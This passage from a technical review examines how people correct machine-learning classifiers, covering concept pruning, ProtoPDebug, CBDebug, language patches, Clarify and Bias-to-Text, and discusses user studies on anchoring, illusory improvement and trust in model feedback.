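The first experiment tested whether people could judge a feature's quality from its word cloud. It used very small training sets, of 500 restaurant reviews and 100 product reviews, so that some features would be poor. In two further experiments, people's feedback improved classifiers that had learned from biased data or had to handle a different kind of text from their training data, such as music reviews after training on clothing reviews. However, groups of people made these judgements. At ten answers for each of 30 features, one model needs 300 answers, and a single overseer would have no majority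 vote to cancel out mistakes.

For images, the equivalent of a word cloud is a patch of a picture. Some image classifiers store typical patches from the training pictures, called part-prototypes, and classify a new picture by how closely its parts match them. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bird classifier whose training pictures of one species, the crested auklet, all contain a small blue square. The classifier stores the square as a prototype and fails to recognize crested auklets in pictures without it.

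Their program, ProtoPDebug, shows the user the training pictures that match each prototype best. If the user marks a match as misleading, the program cuts out that part of the picture and adds it to a list of forbidden concepts, either for one class or for all of them. It then retrains the model with a penalty for any prototype that resembles a forbidden cut-out. One measure of resemblance is:

match = e^(−γ × distance²)

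The distance is between the two embeddings, and γ controls how quickly the match fades as it grows. With γ = 1, a prototype identical to the blue square has a match of 1, and one at a distance of 2 has a match of 0.02. For each class, the penalty depends on the prototype that matches a forbidden cut-out most closely. Users can also mark good prototypes, and a second term then rewards the model for keeping them. The program repeats the process until the user finds nothing more to forbid.

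Unlike deletion alone, the penalty discourages the model from relearning the blue square during retraining. One mark against the square applies to every picture that contains it. Bontempelli and colleagues report that ProtoPDebug corrected models better, and with less annotation, than methods that need people to mark irrelevant pixels.

They assume that users are "sufficiently expert and motivated". Anyone could spot a blue square, but it might take a doctor to see that a patch of lung tissue is irrelevant to a diagnosis. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) also points out that a single prototype can combine several visual features. Forbidding such a prototype may remove something useful along with the fault, so the paper proposes a system that first uses people's feedback to separate the features.

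### What a deletion leaves behind

Pruning "cat" removes one weight, but other concepts may carry much of the same information, and rescaling strengthens all the weights that remain. Suppose the third concept in the keyboard score were "whiskers" instead of "desk", and the cat on the beach had a value of 0.8 for it. The original keyboard score would be 2.7 + 0.8 = 3.5. Pruning "cat" would lower it to 0.8, and the model would correctly answer "beach", which scores 1.2. But rescaling would double the weight of "whiskers" and raise the keyboard score to 1.6, so the model would call the cat a keyboard again.

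Barker and colleagues raise the same concern about sensitive concepts. Someone might want a model to ignore a person's sex in photographs of faces. Removing the concept "male" would leave strongly correlated concepts such as "no beard". Long lists of concepts make such substitutes harder to find. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), a post-hoc bottleneck needed about 300 concepts before its accuracy levelled off, while the volunteers in the pruning study saw only the top ten concepts for one class.

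In the hybrid model, information about the cat can also bypass the concepts, because the extra score comes straight from the embedding, which pruning does not change. When software pruned and rescaled the known spurious concept, accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points in the hybrid and 9.3 points in the plain bottleneck. In the user study, the gains from volunteers' pruning were nearly equal, at 9.4 points for the hybrid and 9.9 for the plain version. The hybrid was still more accurate after editing (73.6% against 71.9%), so a developer might reasonably prefer it even though the removal is less complete.

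Enouen and Galhotra (2025) note in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* that a model may have relied so heavily on an unwanted concept that it performs badly once the concept is deleted. For example, if a model learned to recognise keyboards entirely by the cats that appear with them, deleting the cat concept leaves no other weights to rescale.

The deleted concept may also not match its name. Koh and colleagues found that concept values read from an ordinary network had an average correlation of 0.72 with the true values, compared with 0.84 for a concept bottleneck model. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that concepts are often harder for a model to learn than the classes they are meant to explain.

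The risk is greater when software finds the concepts first and names them afterwards. In *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models*, Byrman et al. (2025) re-examined one such model and found that many of its features did not seem to match their names. They proposed a better way to assign names, which made the concepts significantly more interpretable in a user study, though accuracy fell slightly. If no one checks the names, an overseer who prunes "cat" may remove something else, or only part of what the model has learned about cats.

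### Turning a deletion into training data

Enouen and Galhotra designed a program, CBDebug, to deal with the information about a concept that remains in a model after the concept is deleted. The overseer only has to mark each concept as "keep" or "remove". CBDebug removes the unwanted concepts, then uses them to retrain the rest of the model to make it less likely to rely on substitutes.

First, CBDebug records how strongly each removed concept appears in every training picture. If the overseer has removed "water background", each picture gets a water score alongside its class label. This turns one judgement about a concept into thousands of labels without anyone looking at the pictures again.

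The program then gives each picture a weight, so that water no longer helps to predict the class. It makes a second copy of the data in which it shuffles the class labels at random. In this copy, waterbirds are no more likely than landbirds to have water behind them. Next, it trains a small classifier to tell real pairs of water score and label from shuffled ones. If η is the estimated probability that a pair comes from the shuffled copy, the picture's weight is:

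weight = η/(1 − η)

The waterbird pictures show the effect. In the ideal case, where the program detects water perfectly and the small classifier makes the best possible estimates, the weights would be:

| | Real pictures | Average number after shuffling | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 288 | 0.27 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 825 | 14.7 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 953 | 5.2 |
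| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,729 | 0.78 |

For a waterbird on land, η is 825/(825 + 56), which gives a weight of 825/56 = 14.7. With all the weights applied, 26% of the waterbirds and 26% of the landbirds have water behind them, so neither the background nor any substitute that depends only on it helps predict the class.

Training can become unstable when a few pictures have such high weights, so CBDebug also alters some of the pictures with low weights. For example, it might combine a picture of a waterbird on water with a picture of bamboo and keep the label "waterbird". Finally, it retrains the part of the model that detects concepts and the part that weighs them.

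Enouen and Galhotra tested the program on two kinds of model, a post-hoc concept bottleneck and a prototype-based classifier. It raised worst-group accuracy by up to 26% over the original model and did better than earlier retraining methods. However, the program needs accurate concept scores. If the score for "water" actually responds to the colour blue, the program will give large weights to the wrong pictures.

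Some of the feedback in these tests came from people, and some came from a language model that chose which concepts to remove. The results were strong with the language model's feedback too. If a language model can recognize that a beach is not part of a bird, a human overseer may add little in cases this simple. People can add more when the right choice depends on where the model will be used. For example, Enouen and Galhotra mention an expert who keeps a "spurious" concept on purpose, knowing it will remain reliable in practice.

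## Describing a model's fault in plain language

An overseer can prune only concepts that the software has already found and displayed, but can describe in writing anything they notice. The software then has to determine which inputs the description covers and how the model should change.

### Rules for a text classifier

In *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022) corrected text classifiers with patches, which are short rules of the form "if (condition), then (consequence)". For example, a model that sorts restaurant reviews into positive and negative might treat "The tacos were bomb" as a complaint. The patch "If food is described as bomb, then food is good" can correct this. Replacing every "bomb" with "good" would also fix that review, but it would misrepresent one about the police finding a bomb in the restaurant.

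One part of their system estimates the probability g that the condition is true of a text. Another part, the interpreter, works out a new answer from the text and the consequence. The system then blends this with the original model's answer:

patched answer = g × (interpreter's answer) + (1 − g) × (original answer)

Suppose the original model gives the taco review a 20% chance of being positive, the interpreter gives it 95%, and g is 0.9. The patched answer is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.875, or 87.5%, so the review now counts as positive. For the review about the police, g might be only 0.05. If the original answer is 10% and the interpreter's is 70%, the patch raises the answer only slightly, to 13%. When there are several patches, the system applies only the one with the highest g.

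Patches for slang words raised accuracy on reviews containing those words from 89.1% to 93.2%. The patched model also correctly classified every control sentence, in which the same words had their ordinary meanings. Simple word-replacement rules did nearly as well on the slang (91.9%) but reached only 88.1% on the control sentences. Putting the patch in front of the review as an instruction did worse than using no patch. However, the model was small, and a newer language model might follow the instruction.

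A second classifier predicted whether two people in a text were married. Seven patches together raised its F1 score from 0.655 to 0.729, but six of the seven would have lowered it if used alone. One of those six correctly stated that someone's daughter is not their spouse. With only one patch available, the system often applied it to texts it did not fit, but with all seven it could usually select a more suitable one. A correct statement can therefore make a model worse if the system applies it to the wrong texts.

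Murty and colleagues wrote the patches themselves after reading 10 to 20 of the model's errors, and they describe the intended users as developers. Their experiment is therefore not evidence about non-experts. Writing a patch is also demanding, because the person has to know when the model goes wrong and what it should conclude instead.

*InterFair* (2023) tested user feedback on a text model. Users reduced the bias in the model's explanations by 5% to 8% without lowering its accuracy. Their feedback changed how the system used the model, but not the model itself.

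### How Clarify uses a phrase

Clarify asks the person only where an image classifier goes wrong. Lee and colleagues chose this form of feedback because people often find it easier to recognise errors than to state the rules a model should follow. The process has five steps:

1. The person looks at pictures from one class, such as waterbirds. Those the model classified correctly are on the left, and those it misclassified are on the right.
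2. The person completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it."
3. CLIP, the model that compares pictures with text, measures how well each picture matches the phrase. The program puts pictures above a certain threshold in one group and the rest in another.
4. The person sees the two groups and a score from 0 to 1 for how well the phrase separates the errors from the correct answers. They can then try other phrases.
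5. The program divides the training pictures of that class in the same way and retrains the model's last layer.

A low score can mean that the phrase does not describe the errors, or that it does but CLIP fails to find the pictures that match it. The person can often tell which by looking at the two groups. In an example from the paper, a model mistakes red squares for ovals. If the group for "red" contains blue squares, the person could try "crimson" or "red square" instead.

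The retraining uses a loss, a number that is higher when the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. A common choice is −ln(p), where p is that probability. Standard training minimises the average loss over all pictures. Clarify minimises the larger of two averages:

loss = max(average for pictures that match the phrase, average for pictures that do not)

Suppose there are 20 training pictures of waterbirds and two of them match "forest". The table compares two invented models:

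| | Model that relies on the background | Model that relies on the bird |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "waterbird", 18 other pictures | 95% | 80% |
| Average loss, 18 other pictures | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "waterbird", 2 forest pictures | 20% | 70% |
| Average loss, 2 forest pictures | 1.61 | 0.36 |
| Average loss, all 20 pictures | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Larger of the two group averages | 1.61 | 0.36 |

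Standard training slightly favours the model that relies on the background, because that model does so well on the 18 common pictures. Clarify's loss strongly favours the other model, even though its predictions on the common pictures are less confident.

The formula covers only the class the person described. Training presumably includes landbirds too, because otherwise a model could reduce the loss to zero by always answering "waterbird".

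The formula also treats the two groups alike. If someone enters "water" instead of "forest", the program divides the pictures in much the same way but with the groups reversed, so the retrained model should be similar. Several participants entered "water" for the waterbird class, even though most of the errors in that class were on land. Clarify can therefore benefit from a phrase that names the right feature but gets its effect backwards.

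### Twenty-six people and two datasets

Lee and colleagues tested Clarify on 26 people recruited through Prolific, whom they describe as non-experts, although the participants had some programming experience. After a short tutorial, each person worked on two models, one that classified the waterbird and landbird pictures and one that classified people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, as blond or not. Most of the blond people in CelebA are women, so models tend to misclassify blond men. The researchers chose the class with the highest error rate in each dataset, and participants spent an average of 2.7 minutes per dataset.

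The researchers then retrained a model for every phrase. For each participant, they counted only the phrase that led to the highest worst-group accuracy. The last column below shows how far the average participant's result was ahead of each alternative, averaged over the two datasets:

| Method | Waterbirds: worst group | Waterbirds: overall | CelebA: worst group | CelebA: overall | Clarify's lead in worst-group accuracy (points) |
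|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 63.4% | 96.0% | 31.1% | 95.4% | 29.5 |
| Training with balanced classes | 48.6% | 95.2% | 65.8% | 93.4% | 19.6 |
| Training focused on the worst class | 55.9% | 95.8% | 56.9% | 94.1% | 20.4 |
| CLIP given the class names | 36.6% | 92.2% | 74.0% | 81.9% | 21.5 |
| CLIP given the group names | 55.9% | 87.8% | 70.8% | 82.6% | 13.4 |
| Clarify, average participant | 69.8% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 93.2% | – |
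| Clarify, best participant | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 92.9% | – |
| Clarify, researchers' own phrases | 75.7% | 83.8% | 89.1% | 92.1% | – |
| Training with group labels | 81.3% | 88.1% | 89.2% | 91.8% | −8.5 |

In the two CLIP methods, CLIP picks the description that best matches each picture, with no further training. The last row shows the method of Sagawa and colleagues, which requires a group label for every training picture, such as "waterbird on land".

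The paper's headline figure is an average gain of 17.1 percentage points in worst-group accuracy. The paper does not name the baseline, and none of the methods in the table gives that gain when used as the baseline. An earlier abstract of the work, *Interactive Model Correction with Natural Language*, gives a gain of 7.3 points. The paper also lists a second set of results for standard training, apparently from earlier research, with worst-group accuracies of 7.9% and 11.9%. The size of the gain therefore depends heavily on the baseline.

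An average over the two datasets also hides a large difference between them. Clarify gained 6.4 points over standard training on Waterbirds and 52.6 on CelebA. Balancing the classes alone, without human feedback, gained 34.7 points on CelebA, about two thirds of Clarify's gain.

### Choosing the phrase by its result

Someone using Clarify in practice would choose a phrase by its separation score. They could not choose by worst-group accuracy, as the researchers did, because measuring it requires test pictures labelled by background or by the person's sex. The paper doesn't give an average result for the phrases with the best separation scores.

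The published lists suggest that the phrase with the best separation score often isn't the one that leads to the best retrained model. For at least nine people, the blond-class phrase with the best separation score was "men" or "males". But a phrase mentioning men led to the best retrained model for only four of the 26. For others, the best model came from "pink", "glasses", "buns" or "white backgrounds".

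"Pink" does not obviously describe the model's fault. Retraining may help partly because dividing the class in almost any way gives its difficult pictures more weight, whatever the phrase means. Retraining a model with a random phrase would have tested this, but none of the baselines did so. Keeping the best of several attempts also favours phrases that did well by luck. Lee and colleagues found that Clarify's advantage over the baselines was statistically significant, but their test used the same selected phrases.

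*Measurement Under Selection* (2026), a paper on auditing language models, argues that proposing descriptions of a model's failures should be a separate step from validating them. With Clarify, each person would choose a phrase by its separation score, and researchers would then test the retrained model on new pictures.

The improvement on Waterbirds also came with a considerable drop in overall accuracy. The share of pictures misclassified rose from 4.0% with standard training to 15.9% with the average participant's best phrase. That trade might be worthwhile if the rare combinations were especially important or likely to become more common, but training with group labels gave better results on both measures. On CelebA, the error rate rose only from 4.6% to 6.8%.

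Lee and colleagues also tried a larger version of CLIP as the base model, using only their own phrases. Worst-group accuracy rose from 25.7% to 88.8% on CelebA, but only from 79.5% to 81.8% on Waterbirds, because the larger model was already much better at recognising waterbirds on land.

The participants had a lot of help. The interface used known labels to separate the model's errors from its correct answers, so nobody had to identify a bird. Participants also knew from the sentence they completed that there was a pattern to find. In these respects, they were more like the people Adebayo and colleagues had warned about spurious signals than like someone inspecting an unfamiliar model. They also needed to see enough examples of the rare combinations to notice a pattern, and a new collection of pictures might not contain enough.

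### The phrases people wrote

The table groups some of the participants' phrases by their meaning:

| | Waterbird class | Blond class |
|---|---|---|
| Names the known fault | "forest", "trees", "greenery" | "men", "short haired men" |
| Names another possible pattern | "seagulls", "very dark backgrounds and a lot of trees" | "bleach blonds", "darker blonde hair" |
| Is too general | "birds", "wings" | "hair", "light hair" |
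| Has no obvious connection with the errors | "been generated by ai", "eyes" | "letters", "shoulders" |

Many people found the known faults, and some found patterns the researchers had not known about. The model consistently misclassified people with bleached or "dirty blonde" hair. This may be partly a labeling problem, since people can disagree about whether dark blond hair counts as blond.

According to Lee and colleagues, some participants noticed only very obvious features, such as a large object. Others described the class instead of the fault, or wrote something as vague as "the model is wrong". The researchers think these participants may have struggled because they did not know what the model could do.

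Participants' comments suggest that many worked by trial and error. One enjoyed trying out different phrases, and another sometimes had to combine several features to get a good score. This is a sensible way to use the interface, but a high-scoring phrase therefore does not prove that the person understood the fault. The study did not test understanding separately.

Some faults are hard to express in a short phrase, and others take specialist knowledge to notice. Lee and colleagues also warn that CLIP covers specialised fields such as medical imaging poorly, so a doctor could describe a fault correctly and the pictures could still be divided wrongly.

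### Thirty-one faults in ImageNet

The researchers also used Clarify on a model trained on ImageNet, a far larger and more varied collection. They wrote the phrases themselves, so this test shows what the software can do with expert feedback, not what non-experts would find.

The researchers found 31 groups of pictures that the model often misclassified. For example, it recognised sliding doors inside buildings but not on cars, and it had trouble with terrapins in ponds and sidewinder snakes on sand. On a second collection of pictures, the model was again less accurate on the difficult group in 25 of the 31 classes, so most of the patterns were not limited to the pictures the researchers had inspected. Retraining with the phrases for all 31 groups raised average accuracy on the difficult groups from 21.1% to 28.7% and reduced overall accuracy by only 0.2 points.

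Some of these patterns are not clearly faults in the model. The phrase for the "mouse" class was "desk and laptop", and pictures that match it contain several objects the model could reasonably name. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, point to the same problem in a picture that shows both a computer mouse and a desktop computer but has only one label. Retraining a model to output "mouse" for such pictures makes it match the label but doesn't necessarily make it better at recognizing objects.

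### Letting software write the description

That paper presents Bias-to-Text, which finds descriptions without a person. It writes captions for the pictures a classifier got wrong, picks out words that occur often in the captions, and scores each word with CLIP:

score = average similarity to the misclassified pictures − average similarity to the correctly classified pictures

For the waterbird class, "bamboo" scored 2.85 because it matched the misclassified pictures much better than the correctly classified ones. "Bird" scored −0.09 because it matched both groups about equally. Like Clarify, the program needs information on which pictures the classifier got wrong.

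Kim, Mo and colleagues then used the best words to sort the training pictures into groups and retrained the classifier. Worst-group accuracy reached 90.7% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA, compared with 89.9% and 90.0% using the true group labels. These figures are not directly comparable with Clarify's because the training setup was different. But they show that software can find the faults in these two datasets well enough to replace the group labels, which leaves little for a person to add. The participants' phrases about shades of blond may be an exception, since "man" was the only word that scored above the program's threshold on CelebA.

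Bias-to-Text performed much worse when Lee and colleagues ran it on the ImageNet classes where they had found faults. The phrase they had written for each class was never its top suggestion, and was among its top ten for only five of the 31 classes. For "bighorn", a kind of wild sheep, the researchers had written "rocky hillside", but the top suggestion was "goat". Other suggestions applied to only a single picture.

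| | Clarify, researchers' phrases | Bias-to-Text, top suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the difficult groups before retraining | 21.1% | 45.2% |
| Accuracy on the same groups after retraining | 28.7% | 44.3% |

A lower figure in the first row is better because it means the model did worse on the pictures the phrase picked out. The researchers' phrases were clearly more useful, but the comparison favours Clarify in several ways. It included only classes where Clarify had already found a fault. The researchers could revise a phrase after seeing its score, while Bias-to-Text was limited to its first choice. Bias-to-Text also had only 50 pictures per class, whereas Kim, Mo and colleagues had used the larger ImageNet training set.

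The people in this comparison were also the designers of Clarify, so the result does not show that non-experts would do better than software. Both groups of researchers recommend combining people and software. Kim, Mo and colleagues intend their program to assist people, who would make the final judgement. Lee and colleagues propose that automatic suggestions could give people a starting point.

### Programs that test their own descriptions

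More recent programs do more of the checking themselves. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), an AI agent guesses which visual features a model relies on and designs experiments to test its guesses. Once it reaches a conclusion, such as that a model recognises suits more readily in corporate settings, it tests the model on new pictures with and without that feature. If the results contradict its explanation, it starts again. Clarify's users could also revise a phrase, but they could not create new pictures to test it.

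*GH-ESD* (2025) measures how strongly each picture fits a proposed description, whereas Clarify sorts pictures strictly into two groups. It then checks whether errors increase steadily as the fit improves. A real fault should show this pattern, but a division at a single threshold may look convincing by chance.

Bias-to-Text captions only the pictures that a model gets wrong. *SPELUNKA* (2026) captions every picture, has a language model list the objects, descriptions and settings mentioned, and then looks for unwanted links between these and a given answer. Nobody has to suspect a particular feature beforehand. *SpurLens* (2025) also works without human supervision, using object detectors to rank pictures by how strongly they show a misleading cue.

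A description of the misclassified pictures may not explain why the model misclassified them. For example, the forest pictures might also be darker than the others, and the model might be reacting to the darkness. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using concept bottleneck models, whose answers depend directly on named concepts. Their program groups pictures in which the model got the same concepts wrong, then names the concepts most responsible for the errors. It found well-known faults more reliably than earlier methods, but it works only for models with a concept bottleneck.

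In other designs, people check what the software has found. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, studied errors in detecting toxic comments, which can cluster in comments about a particular group of people. Their software gathers errors that seem to belong together, and an annotator judges whether they share a pattern. On several groups that people had defined beforehand, the method identified the members with competitive accuracy using only 2% to 10% of the available labels. Answering a yes-or-no question is probably easier for the annotator than filling in Clarify's blank.

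Even a yes-or-no question can require knowledge of the subject. *LADDER* (2024), which uses language to find and correct faults in image classifiers, gives the example of a model that detects collapsed lungs in X-rays but makes more errors on patients without chest tubes. A doctor would know that chest tubes treat collapsed lungs, and would see that the model is missing patients who have not been treated yet. Someone without medical knowledge could confirm that the misclassified X-rays show no tube, but might not realise why that matters.

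## How feedback misleads the model or the overseer

Even someone who knows a task well can give feedback that makes a model worse. Giving feedback can also change a person's opinion of the model, and someone who misjudges a model is likely to rely on it too much or too little.

### A better score but no better model

Many interactive programs show people how each correction changes the model's score. In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) suspected that this encourages people to chase small improvements that do not last, and tested the idea on models that classify film reviews as positive or negative.

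All 25 participants had taken a machine-learning course or built models, so the study did not test non-experts. Each person's model learned from 400 reviews and began with about 6,460 words and short phrases as features. The program showed the 56 most informative words one at a time, with examples of their use and the F1 score the model would get with and without each word. The person decided whether to keep each word, and the program updated the model before showing the next one.

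The program calculated those scores on 100 reviews. The researchers kept another 2,500 reviews for a final test.

| F1 score | Before | After 56 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| On the 100 reviews used for feedback | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| On the 2,500 test reviews | 0.774 | 0.763 |

The average participant would have seen the score rise, but the model did no better on new reviews. The fall in the test score was not statistically significant (p = 0.23), so the experiment is stronger evidence of no benefit than of harm. Some models improved and others got worse, and Wu and colleagues could not identify why.

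A set of 100 reviews is too small to measure small changes. A model that is right 77% of the time would usually score between 69% and 85% on a random set of 100 reviews, but between 75% and 79% on a set of 2,500. On average, keeping or removing a single word changed the displayed score by 0.04 to 0.05, which is probably far more than the true effect of one word in 6,460. Someone who makes whichever choice raises the score is therefore choosing partly on the basis of chance.

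However, how positive or negative a word sounded influenced participants' decisions about three times as much as the score did. They removed 28.3 words on average, and the score favoured removing only 14.2 of those, compared with about 13 if they had chosen at random.

Wu and colleagues found almost the same balance among 100 Mechanical Turk workers, who judged 56 words for an imaginary model with made-up scores. This suggests that people without technical training would make similar choices, but none of the workers' answers changed a real model.

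Relying on a word's ordinary meaning is also risky. Qu, Arguello and Wang give the example of product reviews in which the word "problems" predicts a positive opinion, perhaps because satisfied customers write that they had no problems. A person who removed the word because it sounds negative would take a useful clue away from the model.

Wu and colleagues also ran 97,200 simulations with different models, datasets and ways of choosing features. In one strategy, the simulated user started with the most badly misclassified text and changed features until the model classified it correctly, then moved on to the next. The researchers expected this strategy to be the most harmful, because fixing one text can make the model worse on others. But on average, neither it nor the other two strategies had a significant effect.

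The amount of data mattered more. Changing features slightly improved models trained with only 500 texts and slightly harmed those trained with 5,000. Similarly, word feedback helped EluciDebug's users most when their model could use only a short list of words.

These results concern decisions about individual words, many of which carry some information. People may do better when a feature is plainly irrelevant. The practitioners who pruned concepts such as "cat" from a keyboard classifier saw no scores until they had finished, and their models improved on new pictures.

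### Suggestions that influence the answer

Feedback is most useful when it contains information the model has not already learned. But if a program shows people the model's answer and reasons, they may shift their judgement towards the model's, which psychologists call anchoring.

Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, studied this with Mechanical Turk workers who taught a model to predict whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. One group saw only details from a census survey, such as age, education and occupation. A second group also saw the model's prediction, and a third saw the details, the prediction and a bar chart of the five features that had influenced it most. Comparing the last two groups separates the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction.

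Each person labelled 20 cases for a model that had barely begun to learn and 20 for one that had already learned from about 200 correct labels. Ghai and colleagues report that explanations helped people match their trust to the model's quality and encouraged more detailed feedback. But they also anchored people's judgements to the model's and made the task more mentally demanding. How people responded to the explanations depended on their knowledge of the task, their experience with AI and how inclined they were to think hard.

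Anchoring is a particular concern here because the study used active learning, which selects the cases the model is least certain about for people to label. If the model gives one person a 52% chance of a high income and another a 95% chance, the worker labels the first, where the prediction is little better than chance. If the worker copies that prediction, it goes back to the model as if it were the correct answer. Ghai and colleagues also found that labelling became harder as the model improved, because the selected cases were increasingly uncertain.

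The bar chart could have misled people in another way. Most people in the survey earned less than $80,000, so the model started from a strong presumption of low income, which the chart showed as a separate bar. In one example, most features pointed to a high income, but the presumption outweighed them. Someone who looked only at the features could easily conclude that the model had contradicted itself.

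In *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020), explanations influenced people's feedback without making it noticeably less useful. Some participants named the three most useful words for sorting each of 20 emails into hockey or baseball. When the program highlighted the model's top three words, 28% of the words people chose matched the model's, compared with 21% without highlighting. With a more accurate model, the figures were 52% and 40%.

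The researchers later updated the models with each person's words. The updated models' accuracy differed by less than 0.2 percentage points between people who had seen the highlights and people who hadn't. Participants may have known enough about the two sports to reject the model's worst suggestions. People who know less about a subject might copy more of them.

### Seeing changes that did not happen

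Correcting a model draws attention to its mistakes, which could make it seem worse than it is. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) follows up an experiment the same researchers published in 2020. In the 2020 experiment, people who corrected a face detector's mistakes in detail trusted it less and thought it less accurate than people who did not. This happened whether the detector's accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same.

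The people who made detailed corrections in the 2020 study had also heard that the detector would learn from them. Their lower ratings could have come from making the corrections or from expecting the detector to learn. The first experiment in the follow-up separated these possibilities. In it, 107 Mechanical Turk workers each looked at three rounds of 30 photographs in which the detector had drawn boxes around faces.

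Some participants only said whether the detector was right, while others also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones. The researchers told some people in each group that the detector would learn between rounds, and added a 45-second pause to make this believable. But the researchers had prepared all the detector's answers by hand, so it never learned and was right on 80% of the photographs in every round.

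The first experiment does not clearly support the claim in the follow-up's abstract that feedback lowered people's trust and their estimates of accuracy. People who redrew boxes did not differ significantly from the others in trust, and the difference in estimated accuracy fell just short of significance. They did think the detector had changed more for the worse than the others did. Believing that the detector was learning had no significant effect on any measure.

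The experiment was also not a fully independent test, because the data for two of its four groups came from the 2020 experiment.

In the other two experiments, a classifier decided whether passages came from a history textbook or a computer science textbook, and listed the five words that had influenced it most. One group gave no feedback, a second corrected the classifier's answers and rated the relevance of its words, and a third did the same and also chose better words. The researchers had altered the classifier to treat "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" as signs of history rather than computer science. Again, they only pretended to update it in response to feedback.

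| | Faces | Textbooks, first experiment | Textbooks, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 107 crowd workers | 144 crowd workers | 94 computer science students |
| Effect of more detailed feedback on trust | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Effect of more detailed feedback on estimated accuracy | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Change in estimated accuracy over the session | Fell | Rose | Rose |
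| Change in actual accuracy | None | None | None |

The second textbook experiment varied the order of the passages to check that the apparent improvement was not caused by easier passages coming last. Its participants were computer science students, so it is weaker evidence about non-experts, but they too thought the classifier was improving. They also rated its words as more relevant by the end.

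Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast between faces and textbooks to how subjective the feedback was. People can easily see whether a box contains a face, so redrawing a wrong box fixes an obvious mistake. But no single list of five words is correct, so people may come to accept the model's choices as they see more of them.

This is plausible, but the experiments did not vary subjectivity alone. The textbook task also used different material and gave more explanation, as the researchers acknowledge. People who gave no feedback also thought the textbook classifier was improving, so giving subjective feedback cannot be the whole reason.

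In all three experiments, people perceived a trend in a model whose accuracy had not changed. An overseer's impression that corrections are working is therefore poor evidence that they are. The experiments made feedback compulsory, though, and people who choose to give it may react differently. In the email and sparrow studies, about a third of the people who could edit concepts never did.

### Explanations people cannot act on

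People who see why a model is wrong may be frustrated if they can't correct it. Smith-Renner and colleagues tested this in two experiments, each with 180 Mechanical Turk workers, most of whom said they knew little or nothing about machine learning.

Participants imagined that they were deciding whether to use the email classifier to sort their boss's inbox. Some saw the model's three most influential words in each email and others did not. In each of these groups, a third of the people gave no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected the model's answer, and a third named useful words. The model in the first experiment had learned from only 16 emails and was right 76.5% of the time. The table shows the share of people who agreed that using it would frustrate them:

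| | No feedback | Feedback on answers | Feedback on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 27% | 23% |
| Explanation | 73% | 62% | 48% |

People who saw explanations but could not give feedback were the most frustrated. However, explanations increased frustration by a similar amount in the groups that could give feedback, and there was no statistical evidence that being unable to give feedback made explanations more frustrating. Participants' comments suggest that the main problem was the model's poor choice of words, which the explanations made obvious.

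Explanations did not increase frustration in the second experiment, where the model was right 94.4% of the time. But asking people for words without showing them the model's own words reduced trust, compared with neither explaining nor asking for feedback. People may be reluctant to give detailed advice when they cannot see why the model needs it.

People who gave feedback on the weaker model by naming words trusted it more than people who gave no feedback, but rated it as less accurate. The model had not yet learned from their words when they judged it. When the researchers later applied the words, its accuracy rose to 86.2% on average. The same kind of feedback raised the stronger model's accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points, although the people who gave it expected more improvement than anyone else in that experiment.

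Many people expected the weaker model to improve without feedback. At the end of the first experiment, participants predicted how it would classify an email it had previously got wrong. Among those who had given no feedback, 53% thought it would classify the email correctly. Some explained that such programs learn from their mistakes or get better with use. An overseer who believes this could leave a fault uncorrected, expecting the model to improve on its own.

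### Practising on a model's mistakes

Learning what a model gets wrong might help people decide better when to rely on it. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with 234 people recruited through Prolific, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People do this task only slightly better than chance.

For each review, participants gave their own answer, saw the model's answer with the ten most influential words highlighted, and then made a final decision. They judged ten reviews, did an exercise with eight more, and then judged another ten. In the exercise, three of the four groups corrected the highlights, said whether the model was right, and received feedback on their corrections. The fourth group judged the eight reviews as before.

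The table shows the results for the three groups that practised correcting the model:

| | Before the exercise | After the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the model's answer after disagreeing with it | 34% | 28% |
| Switched when the model was right and they were wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the model was wrong | 64% | 61% |

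After the exercise, people were less willing to accept good advice and no better at rejecting bad advice. Both figures would have risen if the exercise had worked. The fall in accuracy was statistically significant. The model was right on 80% of the reviews in each set of ten, so anyone who always accepted its answer would have done better than the average participant.

The exercise may not have caused the decline, though. He and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups in how their reliance changed. Participants may have been tired, since the study took 51 minutes on average instead of the planned 30. The results are good evidence that this exercise did not help people, but weaker evidence that it harmed them.

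The exercise also misrepresented the model's accuracy. He and colleagues made the model wrong on half of the practice reviews to encourage critical thinking, although it was wrong on only a fifth of the others. Participants already underestimated the model before practising. Across all four groups, they thought it had been right on about 5.8 of the first ten reviews, when it had been right on eight. Their estimates barely changed afterwards.

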